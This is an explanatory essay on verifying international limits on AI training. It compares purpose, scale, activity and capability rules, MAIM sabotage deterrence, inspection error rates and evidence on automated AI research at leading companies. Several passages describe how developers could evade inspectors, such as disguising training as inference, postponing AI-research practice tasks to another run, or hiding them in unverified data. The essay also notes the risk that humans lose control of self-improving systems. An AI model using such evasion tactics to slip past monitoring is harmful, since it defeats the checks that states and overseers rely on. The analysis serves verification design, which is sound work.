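# Purpose, scale or capability: what inspectors of AI training can verify

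## What a limit on AI training has to forbid

An international limit on training artificial intelligence (AI) would work much like an arms control treaty. Each state gives up a possible advantage on condition that its rivals do the same, and each wants a way to check that they have. Before anyone can check, the drafters have to define what is forbidden. They could forbid training AI systems for a certain purpose, above a certain size, or with certain capabilities. They could also leave training unrestricted and forbid some uses of the finished system. The choice determines what inspectors look for, and it is hard because a single training run can produce a system that its owner both sells to the public and uses to build better AI.

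### How developers build and run a model

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, programs that handle text and computer code. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts during training until the output becomes useful. A training run is one continuous computation that produces or substantially changes a model. The biggest runs occupy thousands of specialized chips in a data center for months. Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

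Pretraining comes first and usually takes up most of the computation. The developer feeds the model a huge body of general data, split into fragments of words called tokens. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the computer compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and much else, but nothing in the procedure specifies what the model will later be used for.

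In post-training, the developer trains the pretrained model, a general predictor of text, for particular tasks and behaviour, such as programming or acting as an assistant. People may write sample answers for the model to imitate, or the developer may have it attempt thousands of programming problems and reinforce whatever produced the successful attempts.

Inference means running the finished model to do work. The owner can run many copies at once, some answering customers and others working on the owner's own projects. Developers call a copy an agent when it works through a long task by itself, writing code, running it and correcting the errors.

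### Automated AI research and why rival states fear it

In automated AI research, AI systems design, build and test better AI systems. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. Seventeen of them described roughly the same path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of research projects under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles alone. If each generation of AI then builds the next with little or no human work, the result is recursive self-improvement, which some authors call an intelligence recursion.

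Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers had invited 182 people, and they found participants through publications and workshops on related subjects or through personal contacts, so the count reflects the views of people close to the topic more than those of the whole field. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Developments since then have favoured the more worried view. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that the early stages of this automation have arguably begun, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents.

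A state whose AI improves itself might pull far ahead before rival governments can respond. Rendall and colleagues separate three dangers in a race toward such systems: a rival may overtake you, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of the systems, which would hurt the winner too. The risk of war comes from uncertainty about who is stronger. Because AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, two governments can arrive at very different estimates of their relative strength, or one can come to believe that the balance of power is about to shift against it and strike while it still can. The political scientist James Fearon argues, however, that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Rendall and colleagues reply that even a groundless fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack.

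Secrecy makes this worse, because a foreign government cannot judge a company's progress by what it sells if the company keeps its most capable models for internal use. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected AI companies to do this with models capable of AI research, and only a fifth expected public release.

### The proposal to deter by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They expect that any great power would try to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into lasting dominance. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, and both would hold back. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

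Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that states could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattack and, as a last resort, to physical attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that all of these are practicable because data centers are too big and hot to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

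States would aim these threats only at "destabilizing" AI projects, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish from acceptable use. They want inspections, partly carried out by AI systems, so that states can leave alone data centers that run ordinary consumer services. The scheme therefore depends on telling destabilizing projects from acceptable use. According to *Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the original paper does not define "destabilizing" precisely, though Hendrycks has since offered an example: thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Critics dispute whether such a line is clear enough to deter anyone.

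A promise of good intentions is not enough. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful ends. Mistakes by inspectors would also be dangerous. If they take a commercial project for a destabilizing one, a state may attack a data center that broke no rule. The opposite mistake may leave the state unaware of a rival's destabilizing project until it is too late to stop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better surveillance and defences could make covert sabotage and cyberattack unworkable. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable, and a wrong finding would do more harm.

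Even people who reject sabotage altogether need the distinction. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves see deterrence as a way to reach agreements with verification, and any treaty meant to stop automated AI research while allowing commercial AI has to define the same distinction in its text.

### Four kinds of rule

There are four main ways to draw it. A sample treaty sentence shows each.

- Purpose rule: *No party shall train an AI model for the purpose of automating AI research.*
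- Activity rule: *No party shall run more than 1,000 AI agents at the same time on the design, building or testing of AI models.*
- Scale rule: *No party shall carry out a training run above the agreed number of operations unless it has declared the run in advance and admitted monitors.*
- Capability rule: *No party shall train or keep a model that scores above the agreed mark on a test of AI research ability, whatever the party built it for.*

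Compliance with the purpose rule depends on what the developer intends while training. Compliance with the activity rule depends on what a data center is running, and much of that is inference with a finished model. To check the scale rule, inspectors count operations and don't need to ask what they are for. To check the capability rule, they run a set of tests on the model itself.

Some of these sentences ban something outright and others impose a duty. The scale rule above follows a case in Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) involving the United States and China. Both countries would declare in advance any training run above a set quantity of computation on the chips that the agreement covers, and an undeclared run of that size would be a breach. Such a rule lets development continue but gives each side warning. Daley thinks rivals might accept this so long as neither believes that a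 small lead would last. A state that expected a lasting monopoly from its lead would have little reason to sign.

A limit on the scale of training restricts something measurable as a proxy for danger, so a state can comply with a badly chosen limit and still be a threat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says an agreement would ideally ban dangerous AI directly, but calls that goal "currently intractable" because people understand the dangers too poorly. It instead proposes checking that chips are not being used for large training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that even if inspectors could prove that a run stayed under a certain size, or that a model scored below a certain mark, it would take a separate analysis to find out whether the size or the mark had anything to do with the danger.

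### What it takes to verify a rule

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. In cooperative verification, one state (the Prover) tries to show that it is keeping the rules, and another (the Verifier) draws conclusions from whatever it can examine. Most states would have both roles at once.

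The Verifier first needs a defined violation, as nuclear inspectors have. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of material, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can weigh material and compare it with these figures. A treaty on AI would need a counterpart to them, which the word "destabilizing" does not provide.

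Evidence comes next, and can include chip logs, power measurements, company records, interviews and whistleblower reports. Harack and colleagues point out that little of a computer's activity is visible from outside, so spying and satellite images reveal only a limited amount and the Prover has to cooperate. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks: checking that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and checking that nobody has undeclared computing elsewhere. Refusal to cooperate can itself be evidence. The IAEA lists denial of access as a possible anomaly, which calls for follow-up but is not a finding that the state has cheated.

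Evidence is rarely conclusive, so a method of inspection has two error rates, and states need to know both. One is its chance of detecting a real violation. The other is its rate of false alarms, findings against a party that is complying. Suppose inspectors visit 100 data centers, one of which is breaking the rule, with a method that catches a violator 90% of the time and wrongly flags a compliant site 5% of the time. On average they will raise 0.9 true alarms and about 5 false ones (5% of 99):

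0.9 / (0.9 + 4.95) ≈ 0.15

Only about 15% of the alarms point to a real violation, because violations are rare in this example and the many compliant sites generate most of the alarms. The method is not a poor one, since an alarm is 18 times as likely at a violating site as at a compliant one (a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05). If the inspectors could cut the false alarm rate to 0.5%, about 65% of the alarms would be real. Under a regime of deterrence by sabotage, each false alarm is a possible reason for an attack.

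How much error to accept is a political question. In early 1963, Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each government chose its number according to how much doubt it would accept, not from a seismologist's calculation. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Seeking certainty can also undermine a treaty. Krass argued in a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that a system designed to catch every violation detects too much, accumulates ambiguities and suspicions, and erodes the confidence it was meant to build.

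Inspectors also have to reach their findings in time. Krass thought the only workable standard was the ability to detect militarily significant violations early enough to respond. The IAEA applies this idea by estimating how long a state would need to make bomb components from a given material: 7 to 10 days from plutonium metal, and 3 to 12 months from low enriched uranium. Nobody has a comparable timetable for AI. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, thinks an intelligence recursion might run its course within days or weeks, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. Inspectors who need a month to reach a finding would be too slow on Abecassis's estimate, but might be fast enough on the longer projections.

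Published assessments are fairly hopeful about verifying computation in general. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, lists what outsiders could check already or soon. The list includes the amount of computing power, its location, its split between training and inference, the origin of training data, and compliance with safety procedures, but not the purpose of a training run.

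### A data center with two uses

Suppose a company has declared a data center to inspectors, so they don't have to search for it. The company is using it to train a general model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which together give a good estimate of the computation involved. The company sells coding assistance to the public and also employs AI researchers, who write a great deal of code.

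After pretraining, the company will post-train the model on programming problems because its customers pay for good code, which its researchers also want. One of the company scientists who spoke to Field and colleagues said that a model really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine learning research and development). After training, copies of the model can use the same chips to serve subscribers or to work on the next model.

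Under a scale rule, inspectors would count the operations in the training run. Under a capability rule, they would test the model, and under an activity rule, they would watch for large numbers of agents working on AI research. Under a purpose rule, they would have to decide, perhaps during the run, whether the company is training the model for its customers or for its researchers. The company could truthfully say it is doing both.

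## Why the same training serves products and automated AI research

The company in that example can truthfully claim both purposes only if the same model suits its customers and its researchers, and to a large extent it does. Pretraining involves almost the same computation for either purpose. The developer has more room to favour one purpose in later stages, though it is still uncertain how much the training for each differs there.

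### What programming and AI research have in common

Most daily work in AI research is software work. A researcher who thinks of a better way to adjust a model's parameters writes a program to try it, starts a small training run, finds out why the run crashed, and compares the results with those of the old method. An engineer changing a bank's payment system also reads existing code, alters it, runs it and looks for errors. The two may well use the same programming language and tools. The researcher also needs some statistics, knowledge of the field, and judgment about which experiments are worth the chip time.

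Pretraining provides much of this without anyone intending it. To predict the next token in a program, a model has to learn the language's syntax, keep track of a variable from many lines earlier, and associate a function's name with what such functions usually do. The same data includes statistics textbooks, machine-learning papers and forum threads about error messages, and all of it is used to train one set of parameters. If a developer removed the machine-learning papers, the model would lose some knowledge of the field but would still learn programming and mathematics from the remaining data. A company that sells coding assistance can't remove the programming and mathematics as well.

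### How test scores rise together

If the abilities behind a good coding product were separate from those behind AI research, developers could improve one set without improving the other. Some models would then do well on tests of one set and badly on tests of the other. Researchers can look for this pattern in results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically scored problems.

The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Every model gets a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. The expected score rises roughly in a straight line with capability, except near the bottom and the top of the benchmark, where it flattens out:

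expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a sets how steeply scores on a given benchmark rise with capability. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a model one unit better should score 73%. A computer then searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores.

With only one capability per model, the fit would be poor if some models were good mainly at mathematics and others mainly at programming. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that predicted and actual scores match very well. It also analyses the scores using principal component analysis, which doesn't assume a single ability from the start. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then finds further sums, uncorrelated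 with the earlier ones, that account for what is left.

The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly even: 0.30 for graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), 0.29 for programming exercises in several languages (Aider polyglot) and 0.23 for repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified). The test closest to AI research is WeirdML, in which a model writes machine-learning code for unfamiliar data, and its weight is 0.26. A model that scores high on this component therefore tends to do well at both ordinary programming and the small piece of AI research that WeirdML tests.

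Epoch AI compared the components behind the other half of the variation with what random data of the same shape would produce. The second component was on the edge of significance, and the rest were no larger than chance. Most of that half looks like noise, at least with this many models and tests. However, many models lacked scores on many of the tests, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar cases. This could make scores look more alike than they are and so exaggerate the pattern.

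A simpler calculation gives a similar result. Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark and compared the rankings pair by pair. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind. (The note on methods swaps these two figures, but they are close.) Release dates inflate such correlations. One benchmark in the set covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. The figures are therefore good evidence that abilities have grown together over the years, but weaker evidence that, of two models released in the same month, the one better at programming is also better at research.

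Earlier studies disagreed about how many abilities language models have. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, in 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one general factor. The blog attributes the disagreement partly to a lack of variety in the tests.

Treaty drafters would also want to know why a single factor dominates, which is a harder question. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer can only raise all of them together. In the "contingent" one, each ability takes its own work, but developers invest in many abilities because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both cases. If the deep explanation is right, any excellent coding product would also have research ability.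 If the contingent one is right, a rule could require developers to leave out the training that produces research ability, and they could still build an excellent coding product.

### AI at work inside the companies

At the leading companies, researchers already work with the kind of model their employers sell. Researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), total use of these agents is growing faster among researchers than among its other teams. OpenAI announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

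OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. This figure measures how long the agents run, not what they achieve (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*). A failed overnight experiment adds as much to the total as an equally long one that leads to a discovery.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tries to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude does. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of this work, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that the share had been below 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work, but did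 none of it entirely alone.

To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate how automated they were. Claude is not an independent judge of its own contribution, but if the method stayed the same, any bias in the ratings would distort the reported level of automation more than the rise since February.

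The company's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, estimates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the estimate.

### METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic

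The most thorough outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a Berkeley nonprofit that takes no payment for its evaluations. AI companies do give it access and free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The study lasted eleven weeks, until late October, and took the equivalent of two and a half METR employees working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The researchers held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

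Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from all other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this gap may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understate what its models could do, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

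METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

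If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), who belongs to METR but did not take part in the study, estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through extra training compute as well as better methods, so for total progress to double, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computation stays fixed, progress in methods grows only with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speedup takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra's guess is about ten times as much labour.

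Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speedup, but such reports deserve some caution. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found it to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and the extra chips then account for part of the faster progress. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, labour has to grow about 3.5-fold to double progress (2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5). If the compute for experiments also doubles, labour only has to double. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%.

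The two sides dispute how much AI helps, but both accept that a general model, like those Anthropic sells to programmers, now does a substantial part of the company's research work.

### Whether the researchers use the model on sale

Companies can use a model internally before they release it, or never release it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. In Mowshowitz's view, those models also make it untenable to argue, as one could from the public models alone, that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The twelvefold speedup that Anthropic staff report also comes from internal models. At least some of the most useful research help therefore comes from models that customers cannot buy.

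Commercial models also have research ability. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models and concluded that the abilities relevant to speeding up AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. A foreign government could buy access to such a model, test it, and treat the result as a minimum for the company's internal models, but it couldn't tell how far ahead those models were.

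An unreleased model may be the company's next product. In that case, the same training run serves both purposes, because the company uses the model for research first and sells it some months later. If the company never sells the model, the run has served only research, but the company may have intended to release the model when the run began.

### Where the two abilities come apart

Some training does favour one ability over another. The borderline second component in Epoch AI's analysis separates models that are good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, from models that are better at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI thinks Anthropic deliberately concentrated on coding agents and that, without a similar investment in advanced mathematics,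 its models did not become exceptional at it.

Epoch AI itself considers that slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Developers' spending on specialised data, including practice environments in which a model repeatedly attempts one industry's tasks, is stronger evidence. If ability transferred freely between tasks, developers would have less reason to buy such data. But Epoch AI allows that the practice may still carry over well to other tasks.

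A developer could build practice environments for AI research in the same way. The model might receive a small training program and a fixed allowance of chip time, and earn a reward for reducing the prediction error. Thousands of such attempts would probably improve its research ability more than its ability to build a shop's website. Some customers would still benefit, since many firms outside the AI industry train their own models. The size of the difference depends on how well the practice carries over, and the deep and contingent explanations disagree about that.

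OpenAI's November results suggest that agents' ability is uneven even within AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. An agent that programs well enough to be sold as a product can still be unreliable at some of the programming that AI research needs.

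Some models have almost none of the skills that AI research requires. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Large scientific models can be just as narrow. A model trained only on protein sequences or weather records can't write a training script, however many operations its training used, because it has never processed any code.

### The overlap at each stage

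Pretraining for a general model is almost the same whether the developer wants a product or an automated AI researcher. A developer who wanted only a coding assistant and one who wanted only an automated researcher would both train on a huge mixture of text, mathematics and code, and both would benefit from a larger run. Their data might differ slightly, for example in how many machine-learning papers they included. An inspector who watched all of either run would see much the same computation.

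Post-training for products partly overlaps with post-training for automated AI research. Training a model to program, follow long instructions and correct errors helps both subscribers and researchers, and a company that sells coding assistance would pay for it even if it employed no scientists. Training a model to design experiments or speed up training runs mainly helps research. Developers can choose whether to include this second kind of training, and it may leave traces for an inspector to find.

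The finished model can either serve products or do automated AI research without any change to its parameters. After training, the company separates the two uses by the tasks it assigns the model.

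## Whether purpose leaves evidence in a training run

If the company can decide after training which tasks to give the model, an inspector who visits during the run may be looking for a decision that nobody has made yet. The code, the data or the half-trained model might still contain signs of purpose. How much those signs prove depends partly on whether "purpose" means what those in charge intend, what the developer designs the model to do well, or what somebody later does with it.

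### Intention, design and use

People at the same company can have different intentions for a training run. In the data center with two uses, the head of product may want a better coding assistant, the head of research may want an automated colleague, and the chief executive may want both. Their intentions can also change during the run. If a competitor releases a superior assistant in the sixth week, the executives might decide to keep their own model for internal research. The intended purpose would have changed, but the chips would be doing the same arithmetic as the day before. A treaty could count only the intention at the start of the run, but inspectors would then have to reconstruct it from documents and interviews.

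The design consists of the developer's choices about model size, training data, practice tasks and what earns a reward. The developer settles some of these, such as model size, before the run begins and can change others, such as the share of code in the data, during the run. Post-training may be little more than a plan when pretraining ends, so an inspector can examine the design only up to the stage the run has reached.

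A training run's design is also an imperfect guide to what the developer wanted and what the model can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the mathematical objective used in training often reflects only part of what the developer wants, and developers have trouble predicting what a model will be able to do. A company may want only a pleasant assistant and get a capable researcher, or try to build a researcher and get a mediocre one.

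Most of a model's use comes after the training run, although a company may put an intermediate version to work early. Even after training, the use isn't fixed, because the owner can move a thousand copies from serving customers to doing research in an afternoon, and back again before the next inspection. Later use is also poor evidence of what a company intended during training, since it may have trained the model for its customers and only then discovered how much it helps its researchers.

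During the run, inspectors can examine the design but not the later use. The sample purpose rule forbids training a model "for the purpose of automating AI research", so to enforce it from the run alone, inspectors would have to infer that intention from the design.

### What inspectors could establish about a run

Baker and colleagues base their scheme on declarations. The company would report its training code and data, the model's parameters and some intermediate results of the computation, using technology that hides the contents from inspectors. Inspectors must then check both whether the declaration is accurate and whether the training complies with the rules, because a company can honestly declare a run that breaks the agreement.

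Inspectors could check the declaration by repeating parts of the training on a separate, secure set of chips and comparing the results with the declared ones. They could also use power meters to check that the declared work accounts for all the computation done. Many of these tools do not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

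Suppose the inspection methods all work, and inspectors examine two runs, each of which trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. One developer wants to sell a coding assistant, and the other wants to automate its own research.

| Evidence | What inspectors could establish | Difference between the two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number, type and location | None: both need thousands of the same chips |
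| Activity | Training, inference or other work | None: both are training |
| Computation | Total operations | None: the model size and the amount of data are the same |
| Training code | Architecture and training methods | Little: both developers want the best methods available |
| Pretraining data | Shares of code, mathematics and other text | Slight |
| Post-training data | Practice tasks and what earns a reward | Possibly clear |
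| Intermediate models | Growth of abilities during the run | Little before post-training |
| Final model | Parameters and test scores | A matter of degree: both models program well |

Physical measurements can already help inspectors detect training. When thousands of chips train one model, they typically compute for a moment, exchange results and compute again, and this rhythm appears in the electricity they draw. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a meter outside the chips that can pick up the rhythm even when the owner has hidden training inside declared inference. The owner can weaken detection only by varying the real work done in each cycle, and even then, in a long run, the meter detects most of the disguised training within a day.

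Readings from the chips are another source of evidence. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) recorded 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs unrelated to AI. It used more than 1,400 labelled records to teach a program to recognize training.

Both methods identify an activity, and the two developers in the table are doing the same one. Tokens from a novel and from a machine-learning paper are all numbers that go through the same multiplications, so no improvement to the meter will distinguish them. Baker and colleagues consider this kind of classification too coarse for rules against particular types of AI development.

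Inspectors with access to training records could learn more. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure devices that would produce verifiable records of what AI chips do. An analyst might use these records to establish a model's architecture, or whether the developer used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The use of reinforcement learning reveals little about purpose, because the method can be used to train a coding product as well as an automated researcher. The proposal also considers checking which goals a developer trained a model to follow. Inspectors might confirm that the developer used a particular code of conduct, though how to do this without exposing secrets is an open problem. Even then, the code might only require the model to be honest and helpful, which would suit a model for subscribers as well as one for researchers.

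The mix of pretraining data is a weak sign of purpose, since the two developers might differ only in how many machine-learning papers they include. Practice tasks in AI research are a better sign, even though some customers would benefit from them too. But inspectors might miss these tasks. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe suit work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so inspectors could use them to verify a rule about 90% of a large model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it. A small set of practice tasks might fit in the unverified remainder, or in a separate short run after the inspectors have left.

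Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually verify any rule that drafters can express as a measurable property of the models, data or code, such as a limit on the number of operations or a ban on certain practice tasks. Inspectors cannot measure intention, so they have to treat the measurable properties as clues to it.

### How much a clue can change a suspicion

Bayes' rule gives the value of a clue. In its simplest form it uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

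posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the inspectors' odds before they see the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they should hold afterwards. As with the alarms earlier, the likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is in forbidden cases with how probable it is in permitted ones.

Suppose intelligence reports lead inspectors to estimate a 10% chance that a company is training its model to automate AI research. The prior odds are 0.10 / 0.90, or 1 to 9. The inspectors then study the whole of pretraining. They may learn a great deal about the run, but everything they find is equally likely whether or not the company has that purpose. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the odds remain 1 to 9 and the chance remains 10%.

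Now suppose they find an unusually large number of machine-learning papers in the data, and that this happens in 60% of forbidden runs and 40% of commercial ones:

1/9 × 0.60/0.40 = 1/6, or a chance of about 14%

That is hardly enough to accuse anyone. To become 95% sure, the inspectors need odds of 19 to 1, and the likelihood ratio that would get them there is

19 ÷ 1/9 = 171

A clue that strong might appear in 85.5% of forbidden runs and 0.5% of commercial ones. The fairly good inspection method in the earlier example, with a ratio of 18, would raise the chance that a run is forbidden to only 67%.

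Better instruments would not help inspectors determine the purpose of a pretraining run. If two runs with different purposes consist of the same operations on the same data, perfect measurements of both will be identical, and the likelihood ratio will still be 1. Seismic monitoring is different because earthquakes and underground explosions are different physical events, so a more sensitive seismograph may reveal which one took place.

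The calculation also shows why inspections might fail to calm a suspicious rival. Suppose one government starts with a suspicion of 50% and another, friendlier to the company, starts at 1%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 will leave them at 50% and 1%. Neither is reasoning badly, and more inspections of the same kind won't bring them closer. A government that fears permanent defeat may also act before it is 95% certain.

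### Where stronger evidence could come from

This argument applies to clues that are about as likely in either kind of run. Other clues distinguish the two kinds better, but they help only if they remain after violators try to remove them. Suppose 80% of forbidden runs include practice tasks in AI research and only 4% of commercial runs do. The tasks are then 20 times as likely in a forbidden run, so finding them raises an inspector's suspicion that a run is forbidden from 10% to 69%. Once developers know that inspectors look for these tasks, a violator can easily postpone them to another run. If only 12% of forbidden runs still include them, the ratio falls to 3, and finding them raises the suspicion from 10% to only 25%.

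A clue is more likely to stay reliable if faking it would ruin the forbidden project. A developer that secretly wants an automated researcher cannot leave nearly all the code out of pretraining, because the resulting model would be a poor programmer. Suppose inspectors find hardly any code in a run, and commercial runs are 20 times as likely as forbidden ones to have so little. Their suspicion that the run is forbidden should then drop from 10% to about 0.6%. A company that makes translation software might clear itself this way, but an innocent company that sells coding assistance could not, because its models have to be trained on code.

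*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) mentions a possible rule that would limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set mark on tests of AI research. A run of 15 trillion tokens could still include 750 billion tokens of code, so the data limit might not do much without the tests.

Spending can be another clue to purpose. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether a company's declared activities make sense given its interests. They say a major AI company would look suspicious if it claimed to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. So would a developer that trains an enormous coding model but has no customers for it. But a company with a successful coding product has a good commercial reason for almost everything an automated research project would need.

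Inspectors can also combine clues. If the clues are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so 13 clues with a ratio of 1.5 would pass 171 (1.5¹³ ≈ 195), as would five clues with a ratio of 3 (3⁵ = 243). However, clues from a single run are rarely independent. A developer that wants to sell a coding agent will choose a large share of code, many programming exercises and long practice sessions with software tools, all for that one reason. After inspectors have seen one of these, the others add almost nothing, and multiplying the ratios would make the inspectors far too confident. Company documents, staff testimony and later use of the model are more likely to be independent of the data mix, but they are evidence from outside the run.

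The argument is weakest for purposes that require a different design. A model for dangerous biology, for example, would need certain biological data that commercial developers have little use for. Such data could therefore be hundreds of times more likely to appear in a run meant to build that model than in a commercial run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that secure devices on civilian chips could try to detect and block training on such data, so that developers could use it only in controlled facilities. Baker and colleagues likewise consider limits on weapons data as a way to restrict large military models, though they warn that small models may be enough for narrow military tasks.

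Inspectors can also use an unusual design to clear a run. If they confirm that a model was trained only on weather records, they can rule out automated AI research, whatever its owner intends. General models fit neither case, because their developers all use much the same materials.

### An AI as the inspector

No company would willingly let a foreign government's inspectors read its training code, and its own government wouldn't want it to, because anyone who copied the code and parameters could build or run the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes having AI systems read the code instead. An AI would analyse the code and commands on site and issue a short report or a simple verdict, which might tell outsiders only whether the facility was creating new destabilizing models. A human inspector could do the same analysis but might remember or leak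 what was in the files. Baker and colleagues point out that the owner can wipe an AI's memory afterwards, and that an AI, unlike a fixed testing program, can design new tests in response to what it finds.

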